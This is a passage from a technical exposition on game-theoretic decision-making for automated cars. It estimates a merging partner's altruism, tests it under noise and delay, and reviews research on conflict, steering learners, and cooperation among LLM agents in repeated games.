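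Bayes' rule works as before, with these probabilities in place of 0 and 1. If R assigns 60% probability to α = 0.9 and 40% to α = 0.2, an observed give-way raises the probability of α = 0.9 to 91%, and an observed refusal lowers it to 13%.

Misreading is simpler to model. Let ε be the chance that R mistakes one reply to a test for the other. Starting from a uniform belief, the probability that C would let R merge ahead after one apparent give-way is

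(1 − ε) + 4ε/9 = 1 − 5ε/9

The first term covers a correct reading, which means α is at least 1/2. The second covers a misreading, which still leaves a 4/9 chance that α is between 5/18 and 1/2.

| Error rate | After one apparent give-way | After two in a row | After one apparent refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
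| 40% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In a single round, R needs a probability above 11/13, or about 0.85, to merge ahead. At an error rate of 10%, one apparent give-way is enough, and this holds up to about 28%. At 30%, one leaves R just short, so it needs two. At 40%, it needs three.

### How many tests R needs

Suppose C has either α = 0.2 or α = 0.9, and R thinks the two are equally likely. Each apparent give-way multiplies the odds that C is the generous type by (1 − ε)/ε, and each apparent refusal divides them by the same number. The odds depend only on the number of apparent give-ways minus the number of apparent refusals, so three give-ways and one refusal give the same odds as two give-ways.

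To be 95% sure, R needs odds of 19 to 1. Since a fraction ε of the readings point the wrong way, the number of tests this takes is roughly

ln 19/[(1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε)/ε)]

| Error rate | Lead needed for 95% | Rough number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 4 | 9 |
| 40% | 8 | 36 |

The number of readings needed rises steeply because errors make each reading weaker evidence and cause more readings to cancel each other out.

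If C is selfish, R loses 2 points on every test compared with merging behind, so 36 tests would lose it 72 points. R will rarely want to be that certain. With nine later rounds, merging ahead is worthwhile if it has just a 35% chance of success, and R can hardly misread the result of a merge.

This makes weak tests less useful. Suppose R again starts with the uniform belief, and can misread a test but not a merge. With one later round, testing beats merging behind only if the error rate is below about 14%. With two later rounds, it beats merging ahead immediately only if the rate is below about 5%. These figures assume that R doesn't learn its payoff from the test in time to use it, since the payoff would reveal what C did.

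More tests can overcome misreading, but they don't reduce a partner's mistakes. If a generous C accidentally refuses a fraction *m* of merges, R earns an average of 3 − 13*m* by merging ahead. Merging behind earns 1 point, so merging ahead is better only if *m* is below 2/13, or about 15%. Above that rate, R does better by merging behind, even if it is certain that C is generous.

### The lane change in simulation

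Geary and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulation where R couldn't see which reply C had chosen. Each cell of the payoff table had a set of weights for each car on six features of its path, including distance from the lane centres, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. R chose a manoeuvre, planned its path 1.2 seconds ahead and repeated this every 0.2 seconds. Each run ended after 30 steps, or 6 seconds.

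At each step, R scored C's movement twice, once with the weights for giving way and once with the weights for staying ahead. A softmax turned the two scores into probabilities. R then multiplied its belief in each of the three ranges of α by the probability of the reply that range predicts. For example, if the probability that C was giving way during a test was 90%, R multiplied its belief in the range above 1/2 by 0.9 and its belief in each of the two lower ranges by 0.1.

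R started with a uniform belief and faced a C with α = 0.2 or α = 0.9. The researchers compared a passive R with one that used information gain and one that used expected reward gain.

| R's rule | C with α = 0.2 | C with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Merges behind at once | Merges behind at once |
| Information gain | Tests, then merges behind | Tests, sees C give way, then merges behind |
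| Expected reward gain | Tests, tries to merge ahead, tests again, then merges behind | Tests for longer, then merges ahead |

The surprising result came from information gain against the generous C. C slowed down and R briefly led, but R then fell behind C again.

Geary and colleagues explain that as R learned about α, the information gain from testing fell faster than the expected payoff rose, until merging behind looked better. Their formulas don't seem to support this. Let *q* be R's probability that α is at least 1/2. With λ = 1, the value of testing is 3*q* − 1 plus the information gain, which comes to 1.19 at *q* = 0.5 and 1.71 at *q* = 0.7. At about *q* = 0.8, merging ahead becomes the best action. Testing is worth less than the 1 point for merging behind only if *q* drops below about 0.44, which would mean that R had read C's behaviour as a refusal. Perhaps R counted the moments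 before C slowed down as evidence that α was below 1/2, or the simulation calculated the information gain differently. Either way, the run is weak evidence against using information gain.

The success of expected reward gain also needs qualifying, because it led R to attempt a merge against the selfish C after C refused a test, when R thought C was more likely to block the merge than to let R in. The researchers present this as thorough exploration, but they didn't simulate a C with α between 5/18 and 1/2, the only kind of partner that would have rewarded the attempt. They say the exact value of α above 5/18 doesn't affect the outcome, but a C with α = 0.4 would refuse the test that a C with α = 0.9 accepts.

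The results come from a few illustrative runs, with no collision rates or averages over repeated trials. The researchers set the payoffs and path weights by hand. The simulated C saw R's action and always replied optimally, so the runs tested only whether R could read a perfect follower, not a distracted or hesitant one. Each run was a single 6-second encounter. The simulation shows that the method can be built into a car's planner and can produce the intended behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often it would do so in traffic.

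*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) supports the same conclusion with different methods. In the study, a car probed its neighbours before committing to a merge, and it merged more often and faster than every baseline. Two baselines overestimated the chance that an approaching car would yield, and collided with it. Others were too cautious to merge.

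### Counting the same evidence twice

When R updates its belief every 0.2 seconds, it treats each snapshot as new evidence. But a car that is slowing down now was probably slowing down 0.2 seconds ago for the same reason.

Suppose R starts at even odds and each snapshot alone suggests a 60% chance that C is giving way. If R multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each snapshot, its estimate rises to 88% after five snapshots (one second) and 98% after ten (two seconds). But if C slowed only once, for a pothole, all ten snapshots show the same ambiguous event, and R's estimate should still be close to 60%.

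Real driving data can create the same problem. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, trained a Bayesian model to tell yielding drivers from passing ones on a US highway. They found 36 suitable lane-change conflicts, 16 with a yielding driver and 20 with a passing one. They counted every tenth of a second as a sample, which gave them 2,196 samples. A model can fit these samples well even though it has learned from only 36 decisions.

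The same study shows how easily a measure of altruism can count behavior that isn't altruistic. It calculates a driver's Social Value Orientation by comparing how far the two cars move between frames, so a driver who slows down for any reason appears more generous. The researchers also used this score to help label drivers as yielding or passing, and then used it as an input for predicting those labels.

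R can reduce double counting by updating once per manoeuvre instead of once per snapshot, or by raising each snapshot's odds factor to a power below 1. If ten snapshots contain about as much information as two independent ones, the power should be about 0.2. R would have to estimate the power from encounters where it later learned what the other driver did.

### When the reply comes late

A driver who is willing to yield looks the same as one who isn't until the willing driver reacts. Suppose C takes 0.5 seconds to react and R reads its movement every 0.2 seconds with an error rate of 10%. R's first two readings show C holding its speed. If R treats these as two refusals, its probability that C is generous falls from 50% to about 1% before C could have reacted. R may then merge behind C and never see C's response.

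*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a milder case. After the car probes, it first raises its estimated probability that the other driver is aggressive. It lowers that estimate as the driver adjusts speed, and settles on cooperative once the driver yields. If the car had acted on its first update, it would have wrongly treated the driver as aggressive.

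R should therefore include reaction time in its model. For illustration, suppose a willing C starts to slow within half a second 20% of the time, within one second 70% of the time and within two seconds 95% of the time, while a selfish C never slows. Starting from even odds, if C hasn't slowed yet, the probability that it is willing is

- 44% after half a second
- 23% after one second
- 5% after two seconds.

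The longer C goes without replying, the more R can treat the silence as a refusal. But if C speeds up to close the gap, R can treat that as a refusal immediately.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a test with a reaction delay. An automated car on a slip road had to choose a gap between five cars on the main road. About two seconds into one run, it accelerated to see whether the driver behind the nearest gap would yield. After 0.5 seconds, that driver sped up, refusing to yield. The automated car revised its estimate of the driver and merged in front of a more patient one further back. When the researchers made the first driver patient, the automated car merged in front of that driver. When all five drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could join.

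The car estimated how much each driver valued speed over comfort by keeping upper and lower bounds on that preference. It predicted whether the driver would yield or accelerate, compared the prediction with the change in speed since the previous time step, and moved a bound if the two disagreed. The driver took half a second to react, and an unchanged speed during that delay is not evidence of the driver's preference, so the comparison is useful only after the delay. The planner made a new decision once a second, which left the driver time to react. With a shorter interval or a slower driver, the car could have made the comparison too early.

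In 100 tests, the car had no collisions, while three other planners had 0, 1 and 6. The planner with one collision was based on a Stackelberg game, and a difference of one in 100 could easily be chance. The other drivers followed a standard traffic model, and the car was estimating their driving style rather than their altruism.

Delays of whole rounds also reduce the gain from testing. If R learns C's reply to a test *d* rounds late, it has to merge behind until then and has *d* fewer rounds in which to use the answer. With a uniform belief and *n* later rounds, the net gain from testing falls from *n* − 0.5 to *n* − *d* − 0.5.

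| Rounds of delay | Later rounds needed for a test to pay | Discount factor needed if play never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.65 |

A test that benefits R may still not be its best option. If R sees at once whether a merge has worked, a one-round delay in the response to a test is enough to rule out testing as the best first move under the uniform belief. R should instead merge behind if it has one later round and merge ahead if it has more. Under the more pessimistic belief used earlier, where low values of α are more likely, testing is best with three to five later rounds if there is no delay, but only with four if there is a one-round delay.

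### Why accidents can end cooperation

Errors also affect how players treat each other once they are cooperating. Game theorists call this problem imperfect monitoring because players see only an unreliable signal of what the others did.

A grim trigger works badly when moves are noisy. Suppose two players both want to cooperate, but each move has a 1/8 chance of coming out as the opposite. In any round, there is a 23% chance that at least one move goes wrong. On average, the players get through only about three rounds before the first accident, and then defect forever. Their chance of getting through eight rounds without an accident is 12%.

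Tit-for-tat does not reliably recover from mistakes. If R defects by accident, C copies the defection in the next round while R goes back to cooperating. R then copies C, and they keep alternating until another accident breaks the pattern. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, each player gets 4 and 0 in alternate rounds, which averages 2, no better than mutual defection.

Tit-for-two-tats, a more lenient strategy, defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row, so an isolated accidental defection does no lasting damage.

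People seem to discover this for themselves. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, analysed a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 384 people. Dreber and colleagues later compared 278 of these players' gifts to strangers with their cooperation. For most players, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, and for the rest the probability was 1/16 or zero. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

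When cooperation could be an equilibrium despite the errors, people still cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. About 65% used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28% without errors. The most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats, a version of it that punishes for two rounds, and versions of grim trigger that start punishing only after two or three rounds with a defection.

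The successful strategies in these games were lenient, and always defecting did poorly. But leniency can't fully make up for a high error rate. When cooperation was most profitable, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% at an error rate of 1/16 and 59% at 1/8.

A selfish partner can also exploit leniency. Against tit-for-two-tats, C can defect every other round without punishment. With the same payoffs, C then averages 3.5 points and R only 1.5, which is less than R would get from mutual defection. R can guard against this by comparing how often C defects with the error rate. If the error rate is 1/8, a partner that means to cooperate has about a 1% chance of defecting four or more times in eight rounds.

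In the lane-change game, forgiveness means not giving up on C after one refused merge. Suppose R is 95% sure that C is generous, and a generous C accidentally refuses 5% of merges. After a refusal, R's confidence falls to about 49%. Merging ahead again immediately would be risky unless many rounds remain, but R can return to the lower-stakes test.

### Waiting before responding

Delays cause a different problem, because one player may not know what the other has seen. If R punishes C for something C doesn't yet know about, C may mistake the punishment for an unprovoked defection.

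Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, show that patient players can deal with delayed observations by waiting to respond. If every observation arrives within *K* rounds, the players divide the game into *K* + 1 separate threads and respond only to what happened earlier in the same thread. With a lag of one round, for example, the odd rounds form one thread and the even rounds form the other. By the time a thread's next round begins, both players have seen the result of its previous round.

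However, this method delays punishments and rewards, so each thread works like an ordinary repeated game with a discount factor of δ^(*K*+1). To keep cooperating this way in the 4, 3, 2, 0 game, two selfish players using a grim trigger need a discount factor of at least 0.5 without lags, about 0.71 with a lag of one round and about 0.84 with a lag of three.

Each observation also needs a timestamp showing which round it belongs to. The paper's example is two distant friends who mail each other gifts, with postmarks showing when each gift was sent. R needs something similar on the road, because if C slows down just as R gives up on a test and drops back, R has to decide whether C is responding to the test or to R dropping back.

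If some lags can be arbitrarily long, or some observations never arrive, the simple version of the argument fails. Patient players can still provably cooperate if there are two of them and the observations that do arrive are almost perfect, or if the players can send each other messages.

### Learning from private signals

Each player may also be unsure of the details of the game and learn about them from signals the other can't see. Yamamoto (2014), *Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, constructs equilibria for two such players in which neither needs to work out what the other has learned, because each player's strategy is a best reply whatever those details are and whatever the other has seen.

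One of these strategies punishes and forgives at random. A player in a "reward" state cooperates. If the partner defects, the player may switch to a "punish" state and defect, but always has some chance of switching back. Here is a version of the rule for the 4, 3, 2, 0 game with a discount factor of 0.9, when both players know the payoffs and see each other's moves.

- After C defects on a cooperating R, R starts punishing with probability 22%.
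- While R is punishing, it forgives with probability 56% after C cooperates and 11% after C defects.

A selfish C gains 1 point by defecting, but the risk of punishment exactly cancels this gain, so C is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This indifference makes the equilibrium easy to check, since R doesn't need to know C's beliefs. It is also a weakness, because a selfish C has no reason to prefer cooperating.

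In another of Yamamoto's examples, the players don't know which of two prisoner's dilemmas they are in, and the action that means cooperating in one means defecting in the other. Every round, each player gets a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. In the equilibrium, they experiment until they are fairly sure which game they are in, then settle on the action that suits it. They average about 0.8 points, compared with 1 if they knew the game from the start and cooperated.

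Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, show that patient players can get arbitrarily close to the efficient result. The players divide the game into long blocks, and in each block they collect new signals, use their actions to tell each other what they have concluded, and then coordinate. Because they start afresh in the next block, a wrong conclusion does no permanent harm. R could likewise retest C occasionally instead of relying forever on one early run of readings.

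But their result requires that no player can stop the others from learning. The lane-change game doesn't meet this condition when R is trying to learn α, because R's signal is C's reply. If C stays ahead in every round, R sees the same evidence whatever C's α is.

### Whether noise exposes a pretender

With perfect monitoring, a selfish C can sometimes keep a reputation for generosity forever, because a single lapse would reveal that it is selfish. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that such a reputation is temporary when monitoring is imperfect. Their main model has one long-lived player facing a series of short-lived ones, but they extend the result to a long-lived opponent.

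This is because a single refusal does little harm to a good reputation. Suppose R is 99% sure that C is generous and misreads 30% of replies. If C refuses once and R reads the refusal correctly, R's confidence falls only to about 98%, because R will think it probably misread the reply. A selfish C is therefore tempted to refuse now and then, but over time R sees more refusals than misreading can explain and learns that C is selfish.

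The theorem does not specify how long this takes. If C is patient, it may behave generously for a very long time first, and R may get all the cooperation it needs. Cripps and colleagues also assume that any signal can follow any action, and that enough signals would reveal what the long-lived player is doing.

Their result covers only reputations for behaviour that the player would want to abandon once others expected it. Giving way to a merge is such behaviour for a selfish C, which would always rather stay ahead. But if R believes that C is selfish, R merges behind, and even a generous C then prefers to stay ahead. A generous C that pretends to be selfish is therefore not tempted to give way, and the theorem does not guarantee that R will ever find out that C is generous.

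## Moving from the estimate to the cooperative equilibrium

Even if R knows C's α exactly, it may not know what C will do. Suppose C has α = 0.6 and both players know it. C does best to drop back if it expects R to merge ahead, and to hold its place if it expects R to merge behind. Both patterns are equilibria, so R can merge ahead safely only if C expects it to.

### Which equilibrium each player prefers

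If R merges ahead of C instead of behind, R gains 2 points and C loses 5. Even counting its concern for R, C prefers R to merge ahead only if α is at least 5/7. Above that level, C has no reason to feign selfishness. If α is between 5/18 and 5/7, C will give way when R merges ahead, but would rather R went behind.

So the "cooperative" equilibrium in this game is the one R prefers, and only very generous partners prefer it too. R's designers might not want it. If R put a weight *w* on C's payoff, merging ahead would be worth 3 − 5*w* to R, and merging behind would be worth 1 + 2*w*. If *w* were above 2/7, R would merge behind even if it knew that C would let it in.

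### When both players think they lead

A player that thinks it is the leader picks the outcome it likes best and expects the other to adapt. If α = 0.6, the outcome depends on which player each one thinks is leading.

| Who R thinks leads | Who C thinks leads | What happens | R's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | R merges ahead, C gives way | 3 | −2 |
| C | C | R merges behind, C stays ahead | 1 | 3 |
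| R | C | R merges ahead, C stays ahead | −10 | 3 |
| C | R | R merges behind, C gives way | 0 | −2 |

The last two rows show what Geary and colleagues call conflict. Conflict can't happen if α is below 5/18 or at least 5/7, because the players then reach the same equilibrium whoever leads. But with a uniform belief about α, there is a 44% chance that α is between these two values.

In the simulations, runs averaged about 10 seconds when the cars disagreed about who led, compared with 5 or 6 seconds when they agreed. Failed runs were scored as 10 seconds, so nearly every run with a disagreement must have ended in a crash or a standoff. Even when the cars agreed, one that started behind the other could still hit it while trying to merge ahead.

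### Measuring and reducing conflict

The researchers also propose the Area of Conflict, a measure of how often a model of drivers' preferences would lead to conflict. It is the share of all possible pairs of altruism coefficients for which the drivers would aim for different equilibria. Let A be how much more one driver gains from its own preferred equilibrium than from the other driver's, and let B be the same for the other driver. With the usual weighted sum, the Area of Conflict is 2AB/(A + B)².

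In the simple lane change, where both drivers have the same amount at stake, this gives the conflict rate of one half mentioned earlier, because both drivers insist on going first in a quarter of pairs and both defer in another quarter.

Their own model, Augmented Altruism, starts from the idea that an altruist should care about the other driver's effective payoff, which already includes that driver's concern for others. If each driver's effective payoff depends on the other's, solving the two equations together gives driver 1

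effective payoff = [(1 − α₁) × own payoff + α₁(1 − α₂) × other's payoff]/(1 − α₁α₂)

When two drivers both have α = 0.5, each puts a weight of only 1/3 on the other's payoff, because each knows the other is partly content to go second. If R is selfish, as in the main lane-change game, C's weight on R's payoff is α, the same as without the new formula.

The researchers report only the total Area of Conflict, but their formulas also show how much of it comes from each kind of conflict.

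| Model | Both insist | Both defer | Area of Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altruism | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure altruism | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Social Value Orientation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Augmented Altruism | 0.386 | 0 | 0.386 |

Augmented Altruism has the least conflict overall, as long as neither driver has more than about three times as much at stake as the other. But it does so by eliminating the cases where both drivers defer. Cases where both insist, which can end in a crash, rise from 25% to 39% of pairs.

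### What people do

To see whether people drive altruistically, Geary and colleagues had 11 participants drive a simulated car beside an automated one. The participants completed more than 1,400 runs, sometimes as the driver changing lanes and sometimes as the one already in the lane. Before each run, the researchers asked them to drive either "considerately" or "as if in a rush". The automated car was either passive or aggressive, and participants didn't know which.

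Considerate participants consistently let the automated car go first. Participants in a rush got ahead of a passive car and crashed into an aggressive one. This shows that people can act out high and low altruism when asked, but not how altruistic they are in ordinary traffic.

Each participant then did four more runs. The researchers told them that the automated car now used a model of the participant's own driving, adjusted to be more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive, but it used the same passive program every time. Participants consistently merged behind the car when they thought it was more aggressive than they were, and ahead when they thought it was less aggressive.

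The researchers take this as support for Augmented Altruism because people's choices depended on how altruistic they thought the other driver was. But a completely selfish driver would also merge behind a car it expected to block the way, as R does in the lane-change game despite putting no weight on C's payoff. The experiment is better evidence that drivers' beliefs about each other can determine who goes first, even when those beliefs are false.

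### Planning for conflict

In their later work on active learning, Geary and colleagues build the risk of conflict into R's expected payoffs. They use their simpler set of payoffs (1 for reaching a goal, −1 for causing an accident). With those payoffs, a selfish R and C can conflict if C's α is below 1/2. If *p* is R's probability that α is below 1/2, R assumes that C will act as the leader with probability *p* and as a follower otherwise. Merging ahead is then worth

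(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

An R that ignores conflict values it at 1 whatever *p* is. In simulation, that R always tried to merge ahead. The R that allowed for conflict tested C first, then gave way if conflict was likely and merged ahead if it wasn't. But for technical reasons, the simulated C always planned its path as if R were leading. The runs therefore show how R would decide, but not how well R would cope with a partner that believed itself to be leading.

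The cutoff of 1/2 is specific to those payoffs. In the main lane-change game it should be 5/7, which makes the rule too cautious. Suppose R starts with a uniform belief and C gives way to a test. α still has a 3/7 chance of being below 5/7, so merging ahead is worth −2.6 points under the rule, and R would merge behind a partner that had just shown it was willing to yield.

R can do better by treating C's reply as evidence about who C thinks is leading. If C thought it was leading and had an α below 5/7, it would have stayed ahead during the test. So if C gives way, either it accepts that R leads and has an α of at least 1/2, or its α is at least 5/7. Either way, C will also give way to a merge, unless it changes its mind about who leads.

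A refusal is harder to interpret. If R thinks C is equally likely to see itself as leader or follower, a refused test leaves only an 18% chance that C would give way to a merge. If R were sure that C accepted R's lead, the chance would be 44%. Another possibility, also with an 18% chance, is that C has an α above 1/2 and refused only because it thought it was leading. R might win over that partner by making it clearer who goes first, for instance by signalling earlier.

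### Bringing the partner along

In other games, both players may want the same equilibrium and still fail to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a C with α between 1/4 and 1/2 cooperates in a single round if it thinks the probability that R will cooperate is at least 2 − 4α. This threshold is 80% if α = 0.3 and 40% if α = 0.4. R can therefore also use its estimate of α to work out how confident C must be that R will cooperate.

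R can provide some by cooperating first. Compared with mutual defection, R loses 2 points in each round that C keeps defecting and gains 1 point in each later round of mutual cooperation. If C takes three rounds to respond, R needs more than six cooperative rounds afterwards to come out ahead. Once C cooperates, R can keep it cooperating by reciprocating, and by forgiving some defections if mistakes are likely.

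Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, observed agents built on Google's Gemini Pro reaching cooperation like this without being able to talk to each other. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 points. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gets a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but nets 0.9.

In one run, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second cut its to 0.2. The first agent got only a third of the resource, but its payoff rose to 0.57. It kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage the second agent to match it.

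In a second game, two producers choose how much to make, and the price depends on their total output. Both started at the equilibrium output of 5, which gave them 25 points each. One then made the opening move by cutting its output to 4, which lowered its own payoff slightly, to 24, and raised its rival's to 30. The rival reciprocated, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75 and getting about 28 points each.

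The researchers then made the rival overproduce for a round. The first agent retaliated by producing more, and resumed cooperating after the rival cut its output sharply. In another run, an agent began defecting in the ninth round and chose its selfish best reply in the last round.

Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a weight on the other player's payoff, which rises from 0 to 1 as the agents start to cooperate and falls back to 0 in the final round. A weight that changes this much is a poor estimate of the agent's α, and seems more likely to reflect a strategy for getting the other player to cooperate.

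The prompt for the bidding game told agents to signal with low bids, match a low bid and punish exploitation. Agents told to maximise only their current payoff converged to the selfish equilibrium instead. In groups of more than two, cooperation failed when agents saw only the total of everyone's actions. It also broke down suddenly when two producers had very different stakes. The study therefore shows that opening with cooperation can work between similar agents that see each other's moves and have learned the same convention, but R can't assume that any of these conditions hold with a stranger.

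### What R can do without payments

C may also learn from experience instead of working out its best reply. Researchers often model such a player as a no-regret learner, one that over a long game does almost as well on average as if it had always played the single action that was best in hindsight.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a player who knows a no-regret learner's payoffs can get close to their own Stackelberg value, the most they could get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner reply. If the learner has only two actions, as C does, the player can't average more than this in the long run. In the lane-change game, R's Stackelberg value is 3 if C's α is at least 5/18 and 1 if it is lower. R therefore can't average more than 1 point a round in the long run against a selfish C that learns this way, whatever sequence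 of merges and tests R uses. Some no-regret learners with three or more actions can be exploited for more than the Stackelberg value, because they favour whichever action has done best so far and the other player can manipulate that record.

R is worse off if it doesn't know C's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove that no method reliably gets the Stackelberg value from every no-regret learner. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method R might use, some no-regret learner lets R do well in one game but keeps R below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in the other.

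They show that steering becomes possible if R knows more about how C learns. In one of their examples, C has two actions and always adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its payoff. R can spend a small part of the game working out C's best replies and then commit to a strategy. They recommend leaving a margin for error, so that the reply R wants from C remains C's best one even if R's estimate is slightly wrong.

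Being able to pay C wouldn't help R much in the lane-change game, because a selfish C would need at least 5 points to give way and R gains only 2 by merging ahead instead of behind.

### Steering by a mediator

A third party can do more. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2023) studies a mediator that watches the players and pays them. In one example, a stag hunt, two players get 5 points each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the other gets 4. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt, and also for both to gather, and players who start out cautious may get stuck gathering.

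The mediator could promise a small bonus to anyone who hunts, plus 2 points if the other player gathers. Hunting is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Once both hunt, the mediator gives only the bonus.

The researchers prove that the average payment per round can shrink toward zero as the game gets longer. But a fixed total budget isn't enough, because the players can return to the worse equilibrium whenever the mediator pays too little to disrupt it, and every disruption uses up some of the budget.

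This kind of insurance can backfire with an altruistic partner. Suppose a mediator promises R 11 points whenever C refuses a merge, so that R does no worse than if it had merged behind. C then has less reason to spare R, and the minimum α at which C gives way rises from 5/18 to 5/7. The mediator would probably have to compensate C as well.

In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) add the problem that the mediator doesn't know how the players learn. The players use only their current strategy and rewards, not the whole history. The researchers compared three payment plans in a 500-step stag hunt where the players learned at one of two average speeds.

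| Payment plan | Success with slow learners | Cost with slow learners | Success with fast learners | Cost with fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates a belief about the speed | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Estimating how fast the players learned saved about a quarter of the cost with fast learners, but it made failure more likely with slow ones. If success was the main goal, the mediator should have used the plan for slow learners every time, without trying to estimate the players' speed.

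The same researchers also tried a game with ten players, some of whom slowed their learning when payments were high, which could prolong the payments. Small payments didn't reveal which players did this, just as merging behind doesn't reveal C's altruism. A mediator that chose payments to tell the players apart identified them almost perfectly in about 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300.

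### Joining a population that already cooperates

If R will meet many partners from the same group, it may be able to learn how they coordinate by watching them. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) study a newcomer to this kind of group, such as the surgeons in a hospital. They assume that each member is a no-regret learner, and that any two members do about as well together as they would in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

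Even if R knows that both assumptions are true, it can't find a strategy that is sure to work, because members may recognise each other by an arbitrary convention. For example, they might signal their types in the first few rounds and then play an agreed equilibrium. A newcomer that gets the signal wrong could lose their cooperation for the rest of the game.

R could imitate a member throughout, but it might need an enormous number of examples to do this well. A proposed shortcut, called imitate-then-commit, is for R to imitate members for only a few rounds, use what happened to choose a strategy, and then stick to it. The partner is a no-regret learner, so it will then find a good reply.

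The shortcut can still require a lot of data. With three actions and two rounds of imitation, the formula requires about 176,000 recorded interactions to guarantee that imitation errors add no more than 10% of the payoff range to the average loss. With three rounds, it requires about 2.9 million. These are upper bounds, so R might need far fewer, but they show why the imitation phase needs to be short.

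The guarantee also covers only the partner's payoff. In the lane-change game, an R that aims to maximize C's payoff would merge behind, because that gives C its maximum of 3 points. The method therefore suits an assistant better than a driver who wants to get in front.

### When people adapt to being influenced

A partner that gives way at first may stop doing so. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* with a simulated car that planned as a Stackelberg leader and tried to slow down the human driver. Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals.

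People yielded at first but learned to ignore or avoid the car. Online participants passed it significantly more often by the end, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. The in-person drivers also got significantly further down the road in their last interactions than in their first. These drivers had already practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving skills probably don't explain the change.

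The participants had good reason to adapt, since they earned points for making progress and the car was trying to stop them. A C with an α of at least 5/7 prefers R to merge ahead, so it has no such reason to adapt. A less generous C does have one, so R should be less confident that it will keep giving way.

Sagheb and colleagues suggest that robots can keep their influence by being less predictable. Eleven people crossed paths 25 times with a drone that always gave way at the same distance and 25 times with one that varied the distance. The unpredictable drone spent much less time backing away from people. The predictable drone backed away for longer in later crossings than in earlier ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that unpredictability made the influence last longer.

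It also has a clear disadvantage for R, which needs C to know who is going first. If C isn't sure whether R will merge or back off, conflict becomes more likely.

### When to fall back and when to test again

Each time R merges ahead, it also tests whether C is still willing to let it in. If C refuses and R can't explain the refusal as a mistake or a misreading, R should go back to merging behind until it has new evidence.

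Under a formal rule from Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, a player keeps to the agreed equilibrium until its regret exceeds a level that chance alone would rarely produce, then switches to a safe learning method. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the allowed chance of a false alarm is 5%, the limit is about 27 over 100 rounds. R's payoffs in the lane-change game span 13 points, so the limit there is about 350 points, or 32 refused merges. The rule is designed for equilibria in which players may randomise, and it is far too slow for a game where R loses 11 points with each refusal.

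Merging behind is also safe only if C understands what R is doing. If C drops back at the same moment, R gets 0 instead of 1 and neither car makes progress. R should therefore slow down early and clearly enough for C to see that it can go ahead.

While R is merging behind, it learns nothing about whether C has become more generous. It therefore has to decide when to test again. Suppose C has refused a merge, so R knows that α was below 5/18. Let *c* be the probability that C's α has since changed to a new value, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *n* rounds will follow the test and α doesn't change again, testing is better than continuing to merge behind when

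*c* > 2/(*n* + 1.5)

With nine later rounds, *c* has to be above 19%. R should therefore wait 11 rounds before testing again if the chance of a change is 2% per round, or 22 rounds if it is 1%. Merging ahead without a test would require a *c* of at least 49%, so a new test is the better way to check a partner that has refused before.

R should test sooner if it has a specific reason to think C has changed, such as a different driver in the same car or an update to a partner's software. Near the end of the relationship, R needs a stronger reason to test. If only one round would follow the test, *c* has to be above 80%, and if none would, another test is never worthwhile.
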